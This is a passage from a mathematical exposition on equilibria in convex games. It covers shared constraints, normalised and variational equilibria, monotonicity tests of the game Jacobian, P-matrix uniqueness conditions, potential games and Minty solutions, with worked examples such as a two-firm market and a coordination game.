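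In the post-office game, the players' multipliers on the shared constraint are 1 − x_1 and 1 − x_2 at interior points of the segment. They are equal only at (−½, −½), where both are 1.5. At the ends, a private constraint also binds for one player, but the multipliers on the shared constraint still can't be equal.

Rosen's original concept, the normalised equilibrium, allows the multipliers to differ in a fixed ratio. Give each player a weight r_i > 0 and solve the VI over K for the weighted game gradient (r_1∇_1 f_1, ..., r_N∇_N f_N). If λ is the multiplier of this VI, player i's own multiplier is λ/r_i. For the post-office game with weights (1, 1.5), the two weighted slopes must be equal:

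x_1 − 1 = 1.5(x_2 − 1) and x_1 + x_2 = −1,

which gives (−0.8, −0.2). The table compares this site with two others on the segment:

| Site | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Multipliers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, −0.8) | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.2 and 1.8 | (1.5, 1) |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 and 1.5 | (1, 1) |
| (−0.8, −0.2) | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.8 and 1.2 | (1, 1.5) |

A larger weight for player 2 moves the site in player 2's favour. Paccagnan and colleagues describe the weights as dividing the burden of the constraint among the players. In this game, any point of the segment can be selected with suitable weights. With several shared constraints, weights may not reach every equilibrium, because the same weights have to produce the players' multipliers for all the constraints.

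On a product set, by contrast, weights never change the solutions, so in the original market it made no difference whether firm 2 kept its accounts in dollars or cents. With the pipeline constraint, switching from dollars to cents moves the variational equilibrium from (3, 3) to about (0.06, 5.94).

### Is the variational equilibrium the right one to choose?

The main economic argument for the variational equilibrium treats the multipliers as prices. Suppose the pipeline operator replaces the capacity limit with a toll of 3 per unit. The firms then choose (3, 3) and fill the pipeline exactly. To get (5, 1), the operator would have to charge firm 1 a toll of 1 and firm 2 a toll of 5. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) points out that charging different prices requires an administrator who can tell the players apart. If the players are anonymous,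 only a uniform price is possible, so only the variational equilibrium makes sense.

This argument is convincing when all costs are in the same currency, since switching only one firm's accounts to cents would be a bookkeeping mistake. It is weaker when costs measure delay or discomfort, because there may be no natural way to compare players' units. Choosing equal weights is then a judgement about fairness. Paccagnan and colleagues consider equal weights natural when every player contributes equally to the average that the constraint limits, as when electric cars charge from the same transformer.

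Another argument concerns existence. *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) gives conditions under which a game that has a generalised Nash equilibrium must also have a variational one. It then calls the variational equilibrium a refinement, meaning a narrower concept that has a solution whenever the broader one does. On a convex compact set, a variational equilibrium always exists when F is continuous, but on an unbounded set there may be none even when generalised Nash equilibria exist. For example, let two players with costs x_1 and x_2 choose any real numbers, subject to x_1 = x_2. Neither can move alone, so every permitted point is a generalised Nash equilibrium. But both costs fall without limit as the players lower their numbers together, so the VI has no solution.

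Cavazzuti and colleagues also argue that variational equilibria are more socially stable, because they withstand joint moves as well as individual ones. This is true only in a limited sense, because the VI leaves out how each player's move affects the others. Without the pipeline, (4, 4) is a variational equilibrium, although both firms would gain by moving together to (3, 3).

Whether a variational equilibrium is efficient depends on the players' utilities. Kulkarni compares the total utility of players who divide a limited resource with the highest total possible. If each player's utility depends only on their own share, a variational equilibrium always achieves the highest total, while other generalised equilibria can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of it. For example, suppose that one unit of the resource is worth 1 to player 1 and 0.01 to player 2. Giving everything to player 2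 is a generalised Nash equilibrium with one per cent of the possible total, while the variational equilibrium gives everything to player 1. But if players also benefit from each other's shares, the variational equilibrium can also achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest total. If player 1's utility is 0.01x_1 and player 2's is 0.02x_2 + x_1, where x_1 and x_2 are their shares, the variational equilibrium gives the whole unit to player 2, for a total of 0.02, although giving it to player 1 would yield 1.01.

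Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, conclude that variational equilibria do not always have a clear advantage over other equilibria, but that the others are harder to compute and less well understood. Computation is still a common reason for choosing variational equilibria. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) considers only these because finding generalised equilibria is difficult in general. Predicting what players will do requires the other equilibria as well, and *Parametrized variational inequality approaches to generalized Nash equilibrium problems with shared constraints* (2011) recovers them by solving a family of VIs. One such family comes from dividing the shared capacity into private quotas. In the pipeline game, quotas of c and 6 − c turn the joint set into a product set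 with equilibrium (c, 6 − c), and varying c gives the whole segment of equilibria.

### Joint sets that are not convex

Facchinei and Kanzow warn that in practice a shared constraint is likely to define a convex joint set only when it is linear. If K is not convex but the costs are, a solution of the VI over K is still a generalised Nash equilibrium, since the proof did not use the convexity of K. But the VI may have no solution. *Local Generalized Nash Equilibria with Nonconvex Coupling Constraints* (Scarabaggio, Carli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players with costs x_1² and x_2² must satisfy x_1² + x_2² ≥ 1, with x_1 and x_2 between −2 and 2. Every point of the unit circle is a generalised Nash equilibrium, because neither player can move closer to zero alone. None of these points solves the VI over K, since the step to the opposite point of the circle always gives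 a negative inner product.

Scarabaggio and colleagues therefore replace K near x* with a linearised set, which contains the points reachable from x* by moving in directions that respect the binding constraints to first order. At (0.6, 0.8), this set is the half-plane on the outer side of the circle's tangent. At a local generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by moving alone within the linearised set. The equilibrium is also variational if x* solves the VI over that set, which again means that the players can have equal multipliers. Every point of the circle meets this condition with a multiplier of 1, even though F(x) = 2x is strongly monotone.

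If the centre of the excluded disc moves to (¼, ¼), only two variational local equilibria remain, at about (0.957, 0.957) and (−0.457, −0.457). At the first, either player could cut their cost from 0.92 to 0.21 by moving across the disc to −0.457. Small moves can also lower a player's cost at a variational local equilibrium. Suppose that a player chooses a point (u, v) outside the unit disc at cost u² + ½v². At (1, 0) the linearised set is u ≥ 1, and (1, 0) minimises the cost over that set, but moving along the circle to a nearby point (u, v) lowers the cost by ½v². A variational local equilibrium is therefore closer to a quasi-Nash equilibrium than to a local Nash equilibrium.

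In other games K is not convex, but each player's available actions still form a convex set. Jordan and Kamgarpour study constraints of the form c_j(x) ≥ α_j, where c_j is concave in each player's own action. In one of their examples, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and (x_1 − ½)(x_2 − ½) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The joint set consists of two curved bands in opposite corners of the square, and if x_1 = ½, player 2 has no permitted action.

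Their theorem states that an equilibrium exists if costs are continuous and convex in each player's own action, and if at every feasible point each player has a direction that increases all the binding functions c_j. Simultaneous best responses could leave K, so in their proof the players respond one after another. The proof then uses a fixed-point theorem for contractible sets, which can be shrunk continuously to a point without leaving the set.

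The condition on directions does not account for the edges of the action sets, and the theorem can fail when actions have more than one component. Let each player choose a point in the unit disc, x for player 1 and y for player 2, subject to ⟨x, y⟩ ≥ ½. Player 1 wants x to be anticlockwise of y, and player 2 wants the opposite. If θ is the angle from y to x, the costs are −‖x‖‖y‖ sin θ and ‖x‖‖y‖ sin θ. Both are linear in the player's own action, and if we ignore the edge of the disc, each player can increase ⟨x, y⟩ by moving in the direction of the other's point. Player 1's lowest possible cost against y is −√(‖y‖² − ¼), and player 2's against x is −√(‖x‖² − ¼). The players' costs always sum to zero, so at an equilibrium these minimums would too, and both points would have length ½. But then ⟨x, y⟩ would be at most ¼, which violates the constraint, so no equilibrium exists.

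The joint set K in this example is not contractible, because the two points can turn together through a full circle, and that loop can't be shrunk to a point within K. When two players each choose a single number, as in Jordan and Kamgarpour's two-band example, no such loop can arise and the theorem holds.

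## What is lost when the game gradient is not monotone?

When no player's choice restricts another's, convex costs are enough to make every solution of the VI a Nash equilibrium. They do not determine how many equilibria there are, whether a small change in the costs moves an equilibrium only slightly, or whether gradient methods converge. Results on these points usually assume that the game gradient is monotone:

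⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y in K.

F is strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, and strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ‖x − y‖² for some μ > 0. For one player choosing one number, monotonicity means the slope of the cost never falls as the number grows, which is convexity. With several players, monotonicity is stronger than convexity of each player's cost in their own action, because it also limits how much one player's action can affect another's slope.

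### Every monotone game is convex, but not the reverse

Suppose that F is monotone, and take two joint actions that differ only in player i's action. All the other terms of the inner product vanish, which leaves

⟨∇_i f_i(x_i, x_-i) − ∇_i f_i(y_i, x_-i), x_i − y_i⟩ ≥ 0.

This holds for any two points on a segment in K_i, so the slope of f_i along the segment never decreases, and f_i is convex in x_i. A game therefore can't be monotone if some f_i is not convex in x_i.

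The converse is false. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, describe convexity of each player's cost as necessary but not sufficient for monotonicity. The two-firm market shows why, if production becomes cheaper with scale. Suppose that each firm can produce at most 6 units and that q units cost it 10q − 0.75q². Firm 1's total cost is then

f_1(q1, q2) = ¼q1² + q1q2 − 2q1,

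which is convex in q1, and firm 2's is the mirror image. The VI has three solutions, (4/3, 4/3), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and all three are Nash equilibria. In the last two, one firm has the market to itself and the other would lose money by entering. But F(4, 0) = (0, 2) and F(0, 4) = (2, 0), so for these two points the inner product in the definition is

⟨(−2, 2), (4, −4)⟩ = −16,

and F is not monotone.

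Some papers build further conditions into the term "convex game". Jelassi, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2020), in *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding*, also require each player's cost to be concave in the other players' actions and the sum of all costs to be convex. These conditions do imply monotonicity. They make the Nikaido-Isoda function Ψ(x, y), the players' total saving from switching separately from x to y, convex in x and concave in y. Since Ψ is zero when x = y, the tangent inequalities in x and in y give

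⟨F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ Ψ(x, y) ≤ ⟨F(x), x − y⟩,

and comparing the two ends gives the definition of monotonicity. The original market meets the extra conditions, but the market with economies of scale does not, because the sum of the firms' costs is not convex. A theorem about "convex games" in this narrower sense may therefore fail for a game that is convex in the usual sense.

### Testing the game Jacobian

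Let J(x) be the game Jacobian, and let d = x − y. Integrating the derivative of F along the segment from y to x gives

⟨F(x) − F(y), d⟩ = ∫ ⟨d, J(y + td)d⟩ dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

⟨d, Jd⟩ depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, ½(J + Jᵀ). If K has interior points and F is continuously differentiable, F is monotone exactly when the eigenvalues of this symmetric part are all at least zero everywhere in K. It is strongly monotone exactly when they are all at least some fixed μ > 0 everywhere in K. If K has no interior, as with probability vectors, these conditions on ⟨d, Jd⟩ need to hold only for directions d along K.

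In the original market, J has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues 1 and 3, so F is strongly monotone with μ = 1. With economies of scale, J has rows (½, 1) and (1, ½) and eigenvalues 3/2 and −½. The eigenvalue −½ has eigenvector (1, −1), which corresponds to shifting output from one firm to the other.

When two players choose one number each, the off-diagonal entries affect the test only through their sum. In a two-player zero-sum game that sum is zero, so the game is monotone if each player's cost is convex in their own action. The same cancellation occurs when actions have several components. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour state this result for zero-sum games in general, but it requires exactly two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose cost is minus the sum of the other two costs. This leaves F unchanged, so if the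 original game was not monotone, neither is the new one.

### What monotonicity guarantees

Uniqueness under strict monotonicity takes two lines. If x* and y* both solve the VI, then

⟨F(x*), y* − x*⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0,

and adding these gives ⟨F(x*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ 0. Strict monotonicity allows this only if x* = y*.

If F is monotone and continuous but not strictly monotone, there may be several solutions, but they form a convex set. This is because the solutions are exactly the points x* in K with ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K, which is the Minty form of the problem. For each fixed x this inequality is linear in x*, so it defines a half-space, and the intersection of these half-spaces with K is convex. A monotone game therefore has either no equilibrium, one equilibrium or infinitely many. For example, Betty and Sue, who each want their heating to match the other's,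 play a monotone game whose equilibria form a line. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour give the same example with one player's sign reversed. Their other example, matching pennies, is monotone but not strictly monotone, and has only one equilibrium.

Strict monotonicity does not guarantee existence when the action sets are unbounded. A single player with cost eˣ on the whole line has a strictly increasing slope but no minimum. Strong monotonicity does guarantee it if F is continuous. Fix a point z in K and solve the VI over the part of K within a distance R of z, which is compact. The solution x_R satisfies ⟨F(x_R), z − x_R⟩ ≥ 0, so

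μ‖x_R − z‖² ≤ ⟨F(x_R) − F(z), x_R − z⟩ ≤ ⟨F(z), z − x_R⟩ ≤ ‖F(z)‖‖x_R − z‖.

So x_R is always within ‖F(z)‖/μ of z. If R is larger than this, x_R lies strictly inside the artificial limit, and a short enough step from x_R towards any point of K stays inside it. Therefore x_R solves the VI over all of K.

Strong monotonicity also limits the effect of errors in the model. Suppose that the true game gradient is F + E, where E is the error, and that its VI has the solution y*. Adding the two inequalities as before gives

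‖x* − y*‖ ≤ ‖E(y*)‖/μ.

If customers in the original market pay 0.1 more for firm 1's product, the equilibrium can move by at most 0.1. It moves by about 0.075, to outputs of roughly 4.07 and 3.97. Betty and Sue's game has no such bound. If both choose between −1 and 1 and Betty comes to prefer being 0.001 warmer than Sue, while Sue still matches Betty, the only equilibrium left is (1, 1). If the players had been at (−1, −1) before, this 0.001 change would have moved them both across their entire range.

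### A coordination game with three equilibria

Let two players choose x_1 and x_2 between −1 and 1, with costs

f_1 = ½x_1² − 2x_1x_2 and f_2 = ½x_2² − 2x_1x_2.

Each cost is convex in its owner's action, and F(x) = (x_1 − 2x_2, x_2 − 2x_1). Player 1's best response is 2x_2, cut off at −1 and 1, and player 2's is 2x_1, cut off in the same way. If both actions lie strictly inside the interval, then x_1 = 2x_2 and x_2 = 2x_1, so both are zero. If one player is at an end, the other's best response is the same end. The VI therefore has three solutions:

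| Solution | Game gradient | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1.5 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1.5 |

All three solutions are Nash equilibria, so the equivalence still holds. But they don't form a convex set, and the VI gives no reason to expect one rather than another. At (0, 0), neither player gains by moving alone, but both would be better off if they moved together to either of the other equilibria.

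The Jacobian has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), and its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. If we replace the coefficient 2 in both costs by a number c ≥ 0, the eigenvalues become 1 + c and 1 − c. The game is strongly monotone exactly when c < 1, and these are also the only values of c for which (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. At c = 1 it is Betty and Sue's game, which has a line of equilibria, and for every c above 1 there are three.

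With more players, monotonicity also depends on the pattern of influence. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) studies games in which each player's cost depends on a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions. In one version, player i has the cost ½x_i² + (kz_i − a_i)x_i, where z_i is this sum, a_i is a constant and k measures the strength of the influence. If all N players influence one another with weight 1, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 1 + k(N − 1) and 1 − k. When k is negative, players want to follow one another, and F is monotone only if |k| is at most 1/(N − 1), which is 0.1 for eleven players. When k is positive, a player does less if the others do more, and F is monotone for every N as long as k is at most 1. The original market is of this second type, with k = ½ once we halve all the costs, so it stays monotone however many firms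 are added.

### Rosen's weights

A game can fail the monotonicity test merely because of the units in which the players measure their costs. If firm 2 in the original market keeps its accounts in cents, the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (100, 200). For the direction d = (10, −1),

⟨d, Jd⟩ = 200 − 1010 + 200 = −610,

so F is no longer monotone, although (4, 4) is still the only equilibrium.

Rosen's condition for uniqueness avoids this problem. In terms of costs, it requires that for some positive weights r_1, ..., r_N

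Σ_i r_i ⟨∇_i f_i(x) − ∇_i f_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩ > 0 for all x ≠ y in K.

Rosen worked with payoffs and used the term "diagonal strict concavity" for strict monotonicity of the weighted game gradient. On a product set, the weights don't change the solutions, so the two-line proof shows that the game has at most one equilibrium. With a shared constraint, the weights can affect the solutions, and the condition gives at most one normalised equilibrium for the chosen weights.

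For two players with quadratic costs and one number each, we can say exactly when suitable weights exist. Let h_1 and h_2 be the players' own second derivatives, both positive, and let c_12 and c_21 be the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian. If c_12 and c_21 have opposite signs, we can choose weights that make them cancel. If they have the same sign, the best weights make the two weighted entries equal, and the test becomes

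h_1h_2 > c_12c_21.

Suitable weights exist only if the slopes of the two best-response lines have a product below 1. In the coordination game both slopes are 2, so their product is 4 and no weights work.

Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, discuss a game in which Rosen's condition is hard to check. Players bid for shares of a resource, such as network capacity. Each pays their bid and receives a share proportional to it. With two players who value the whole resource at 1, the costs are

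f_i = b_i − b_i/(b_1 + b_2).

Altman and colleagues show that the weighted Jacobian is not positive definite when one bid is zero, whatever the weights, and they could not establish whether Rosen's condition itself holds. It does hold for positive bids and equal weights, because the cross derivatives, (b_2 − b_1)/(b_1 + b_2)³ and (b_1 − b_2)/(b_1 + b_2)³, sum to zero and the own second derivatives are positive. The cross derivatives cancel because the players divide a fixed total, so the part of the costs that links them is the same as in a zero-sum game. A zero bid can't be part of an equilibrium, because the other player would win everything with any positive bid and would always prefer a smaller one. The equilibrium with bids of ¼ each is therefore unique.

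### Matrix games

Nash's finite games are all convex, but few of them are monotone. Let two players choose probability vectors x and y, with expected costs xᵀAy and xᵀBy, where A and B are the players' cost matrices. Then F(x, y) = (Ay, Bᵀx). If u is the difference between two choices of x and v the difference between two choices of y, the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is

uᵀAv + vᵀBᵀu = uᵀ(A + B)v.

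The entries of u and v each sum to zero, and short vectors of this kind in every direction are possible. Replacing v by −v reverses the sign of the expression, so it can't be nonnegative for all u and v unless it is always zero. The game is therefore monotone exactly when

uᵀ(A + B)v = 0 for all u and v whose entries sum to zero.

This condition means that each entry of A + B is the sum of a number p_i that depends only on its row and a number q_j that depends only on its column. Subtracting q_j from each entry in column j of A gives a matrix A′ with the same best responses for player 1, because player 2 chooses the column. Player 2's cost matrix B is −A′ with p_i added to each entry in row i, which doesn't affect player 2's best responses because player 1 chooses the row. So the game has the same best responses, and hence the same equilibria, as the zero-sum game with costs A′ and −A′.

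Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, prove that these row and column changes preserve the equilibria, as does multiplying one player's costs by a positive number, which is the counterpart of Rosen's weights. The games that these operations can turn into zero-sum games are the ones Moulin and Vial named strategically zero-sum in 1978. They are exactly the matrix games with a monotone weighted game gradient. Heyman and Gupta's algorithm identifies them in time proportional to the number of matrix entries and returns an equivalent zero-sum game.

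Such games are rare because the condition is a set of equations. If each player has three options, A + B must satisfy four independent equations. A game with randomly drawn costs has probability zero of meeting the condition, even if the weights can be chosen freely.

A game can have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game and still not be monotone, as a prisoner's dilemma shows. Two suspects each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both betray. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other gets four years. Betrayal is always better, so the game has a single equilibrium. If p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of betraying, the slopes of the suspects' expected sentences in their own probabilities are −1 − p_2 and −1 − p_1. The Jacobian of these slopes has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so the game is not monotone. If we change the four years to three, betrayal saves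 exactly one year whatever the other suspect does. The slopes are then constant and the game is monotone, with the same equilibrium. Heyman and Gupta define strategic equivalence as having the same equilibria, and by that definition both versions are equivalent to a zero-sum game in which each player has one option that is always better.

### Uniqueness under weaker conditions

Monotonicity adds up all the players' terms in the inner product. On a product set, uniqueness requires less. Parise and Ozdaglar call F a uniform block P-function if there is some η > 0 such that

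max over i of ⟨∇_i f_i(x) − ∇_i f_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩ ≥ η‖x − y‖² for all x and y in K.

Only the largest term has to be positive, so strong monotonicity implies this condition. The condition also implies that there is at most one solution. If there were two, each player's first-order condition would hold separately at both. Adding the two inequalities for each player, as before, would then show that no term is positive, which contradicts the condition. If F is continuous and the action sets are closed and convex, the condition also guarantees that a solution exists, even when the sets are unbounded. The uniform P-function condition is weaker still. It compares single coordinates instead of players and guarantees exactly one solution when K is a box.

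The corresponding tests use P-matrices, which are square matrices whose principal minors are all positive. A principal minor is the determinant that remains after deleting some rows and the columns with the same numbers. The uniform P-matrix condition is a strengthened version that holds with one constant across the whole joint set, and it makes F a uniform P-function. The P_Υ condition uses a smaller matrix Υ with one row per player. Its diagonal entries are the smallest own-action curvatures found anywhere in K, and its off-diagonal entries are minus the largest effects of one player's action on another's derivative. The condition requires Υ to be a P-matrix, which roughly means that own effects outweigh cross effects. It ignores the signs of the cross effects, so it can fail in games that are strongly monotone:

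| Game | Rows of the Jacobian | Monotone? | P-matrix? | P_Υ? | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Market, firm 2 in cents | (2, 1), (100, 200) | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Costs ½x_1² + 3x_1x_2 and ½x_2² − 3x_1x_2 | (1, 3), (−3, 1) | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Coordination game | (1, −2), (−2, 1) | No | No | No | 3 |
| Costs ½x_1² + 2x_1x_2 and ½x_2² + 3x_1x_2, actions at least 0 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | No | No | No | 1 |

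When two players each choose a single number, the P-matrix test is the same as h_1h_2 > c_12c_21, the condition for Rosen's weights to exist. In larger games, the P-matrix test is weaker than requiring Rosen's weights to exist.

The last game in the table comes from Arefizadeh and Nedić. Player 1's slope is x_1 + 2x_2 and player 2's is 3x_1 + x_2. If either player chose a positive action, both slopes would be positive, and that player would do better by choosing less. So (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. The game still fails every test so far, and its Jacobian has determinant −5. The equilibrium is unique only because of the lower limit of 0 on actions. If we allow actions down to −1, (−1, 3) and (2, −1) also become equilibria. If the Jacobian were a P-matrix, the game would have exactly one equilibrium for any lower limits.

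The P-conditions don't extend uniqueness to games with non-convex costs. Arefizadeh and Nedić proved in 2026 that the uniform P-matrix condition and the P_Υ condition each imply that every player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own action. The uniform P-matrix condition implies this because the matrix of a player's own second derivatives is one of the blocks whose minors must be positive, and a symmetric matrix with positive principal minors is positive definite. The P_Υ condition implies it directly because the diagonal entries of Υ are positive. Parise and Ozdaglar therefore didn't need to assume separately that costs are convex. If a game satisfies either condition, the solution of the VI is a Nash equilibrium, and no further check is needed.

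### Potential games

In a potential game, where F is the gradient of a function φ, F is monotone exactly when φ is convex, and strongly monotone exactly when φ is strongly convex. If the game is also convex, φ is convex in each player's action separately, because φ and f_i have the same derivative in x_i, but monotonicity requires φ to be convex in all the actions jointly.

The coordination game has the potential

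φ(x) = ½x_1² + ½x_2² − 2x_1x_2.

φ is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals −1. It has a saddle point at (0, 0), because it falls when the players move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions or when only one of them moves. A saddle point of φ can be a Nash equilibrium because no player alone can make the joint move that would lower φ. If φ is convex, it has no such saddle points, and the Nash equilibria are exactly its minimisers.

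A game without a potential may have the same equilibria as a game with a convex one. On an interval, the first-order condition depends only on whether the slope is positive, negative or zero. So if K is a box, we can replace F with any function whose components have the same signs at every point without changing the solutions of the VI. Zenou and Zhou (2022) use this in *Network Games Made Simple* to turn several network games into minimisation problems. In one of these games, all players benefit from one another's contributions to a public good, and the equilibrium is unique when the costs of contributing are suitably convex, whereas an earlier model with linear costs has a continuum of equilibria.

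The method also works for Arefizadeh and Nedić's game. When both actions are at least zero, the slopes x_1 + 2x_2 and 3x_1 + x_2 are positive except at (0, 0), and so is x_1 + x_2. We can therefore replace both slopes with x_1 + x_2, which gives the gradient of the convex potential ½(x_1 + x_2)². Its only minimum over the permitted actions is at (0, 0), which confirms that this non-monotone game has one equilibrium.

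## When does the Minty form of the inequality guarantee a Nash equilibrium?

If the game gradient F is monotone and continuous, the VI and its Minty form have the same solutions. Without monotonicity, the Minty form may have fewer solutions or none. But every Minty solution is a Nash equilibrium, even if the players' costs are not convex.

### The two inequalities

The ordinary VI requires that ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K. A point x* in K is a Minty solution if

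⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K.

The first inequality uses only the value of F at x*, while the second uses its value at every other point x and requires −F(x) to make an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction from x to x*. So if all the players continuously adjust their actions in the direction −F(x), their distance from a Minty solution never grows.

In the original two-firm market, (4, 4) is a Minty solution. At outputs of 4 + a and 4 + b, the game gradient is (2a + b, a + 2b), and its inner product with (a, b) is

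2a² + 2ab + 2b² = a² + b² + (a + b)²,

which is never negative.

Many papers call an ordinary solution "strong" and a Minty solution "weak", although the Minty condition is stricter when F is continuous. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) lists "coherence" and "variationally stable" as other names for the assumption that a Minty solution exists.

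Minty's lemma says that if K is convex and F is continuous, every Minty solution solves the ordinary VI. To prove it, take any x in K and let x_t = x* + t(x − x*) for t between 0 and 1. This point is in K, so the Minty inequality applies to it and gives

t⟨F(x_t), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0.

Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. Then x_t tends to x*, and by continuity ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0. For the converse, if x* solves the VI and F is monotone, then

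⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0.

Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025) point out in *On Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* that the first half needs only continuity and the second only monotonicity. Without continuity, the first half can fail. On the interval from −1 to 1, let F(x) be 1 for positive x and −1 otherwise. This is the slope of |x|, with the subgradient −1 chosen at the kink. The Minty inequality holds at 0 because F(x)x = |x| ≥ 0, but F(0) = −1, so the ordinary inequality fails for every positive x.

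### Why a Minty solution is a global minimum

Suppose that a single player has a continuously differentiable cost f, and that x* is a Minty solution for F = ∇f. With x_t as before,

f(x) − f(x*) = ∫ ⟨∇f(x_t), x − x*⟩ dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Since x − x* = (x_t − x*)/t, the integrand is 1/t times the left side of the Minty inequality at x_t, so it is never negative. Therefore f(x) ≥ f(x*) for every x in K. This is Huang and Zhang's proof in slightly different notation. It requires K to be convex, so that the segment from x* to x lies in K, but it doesn't require f to be convex.

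The same argument, applied to part of the segment, shows that the cost never falls as the player moves straight away from x*. Conversely, if the cost never falls along any straight line out of x*, then its slope at every x in the direction x − x* is nonnegative, which is the Minty inequality.

A cost with this property need not even be quasi-convex. Suppose a player can choose any pair (u, v), with cost u²v². The inner product of the gradient with (u, v) is 4u²v², which is never negative, so the origin is a Minty solution. But the cost is 0 at (4, 0) and (0, 4) and 16 at their midpoint, (2, 2). Every point on the two axes is a global minimum, yet only the origin is a Minty solution. The point (4, 0), for example, is not one because the cost rises to 16 and then falls along the straight path to (0, 4).

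The same thing happens with the cost −x² on the interval from −1 to 1, where the path from one global minimum to the other passes over the maximum at 0. At x* = 1 the Minty expression is −2x(x − 1), which is −1.5 when x = −½, so 1 is not a Minty solution. By symmetry neither is −1, and 0 fails because −2x² is negative for every nonzero x. The problem therefore has no Minty solution, even though it has two global minima.

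### From one player to several

In a game, F is the game gradient and K is the product set. Let x* be a Minty solution, and apply the inequality to a joint action in which only player i departs from x*. Every other player's term vanishes, leaving

⟨∇_i f_i(x_i, x*_-i), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x_i in K_i.

Huang and Zhang call a point that satisfies this for every player a Minty-Nash equilibrium. Each player's action is then a Minty solution of that player's own problem, so by the integral argument it is a best response. They set out the resulting chain for two players, and it holds for any number. Each condition in this table implies the one below it:

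| Concept | Condition | Where the derivatives are taken |
|---|---|---|
| Minty solution of the joint VI | ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K | At every joint action |
| Minty-Nash equilibrium | ⟨∇_i f_i(x_i, x*_-i), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0 for every i and x_i | Where one player has moved |
| Nash equilibrium | f_i(x_i, x*_-i) ≥ f_i(x*) for every i and x_i | None needed |
| Quasi-Nash equilibrium | ⟨∇_i f_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0 for every i and x_i | At x* only |

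The first two steps also work under a shared constraint if the joint set is convex. If player i can move to y_i while the others' strategies stay fixed, every point on the segment from x_i* to y_i is also feasible, so the integral argument still applies. A Minty solution over the joint set is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium, even if the costs are not convex. By Minty's lemma, it is also a variational equilibrium.

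None of the implications holds in reverse. For the cost −x², the point 0 is a quasi-Nash equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and 1 is a Nash equilibrium but not a Minty-Nash one. A counterexample for the first step needs at least two players, because with one player the first two concepts coincide. The coordination game provides it. It is a convex game, so its three Nash equilibria, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), are all Minty-Nash. A Minty solution would have to be one of them, but each fails:

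- At x = (−1, −1), the game gradient is (1, 1), and its inner product with the step from (1, 1) to x is −4. This rules out (1, 1).
- By symmetry, x = (1, 1) rules out (−1, −1).
- At x = (1, 1), the game gradient is (−1, −1), and its inner product with the step from (0, 0) is −2. This rules out (0, 0).

So convex costs make the last three concepts equivalent to each other, but not to the first. The Minty inequality for the joint VI also covers deviations by several players at once. In this game, a joint deviation leads to another equilibrium, where the players have no reason to move back.

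Huang and Zhang measure the distance from a Minty solution with the dual gap,

H(x) = max over y in K of ⟨F(y), x − y⟩,

which is never negative and is zero exactly at the Minty solutions. In the coordination game H(0, 0) = 2. H is convex, as a maximum of linear functions of x, and here H(−x) = H(x), so no other point has a smaller value. The point that comes closest to being a Minty solution is the equilibrium with the highest cost for both players.

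### What a Minty solution implies about other solutions

Suppose that x* is a Minty solution and y* is any other solution of the VI. The Minty inequality at y* gives ⟨F(y*), y* − x*⟩ ≥ 0, and the ordinary inequality gives ⟨F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0, so

⟨F(y*), y* − x*⟩ = 0.

The game gradient at y* must be zero or perpendicular to the line joining the two solutions. Once some solutions are known, this condition is a quick way to exclude candidates. In the list above, it rules out all three equilibria.

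Solutions of the VI that are not Minty solutions need not be Nash equilibria. For the cost x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, −1 is a Minty solution because 3x²(x + 1) is never negative, but 0 also solves the VI and does not minimize the cost. An algorithm that solves the VI may therefore not find an equilibrium. Huang and Zhang prove that their method reaches approximate solutions of the VI whenever a Minty solution exists, but note that these need not be approximate Minty solutions.

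Under a stronger condition there are no other solutions. A strong Minty solution is a point x* with

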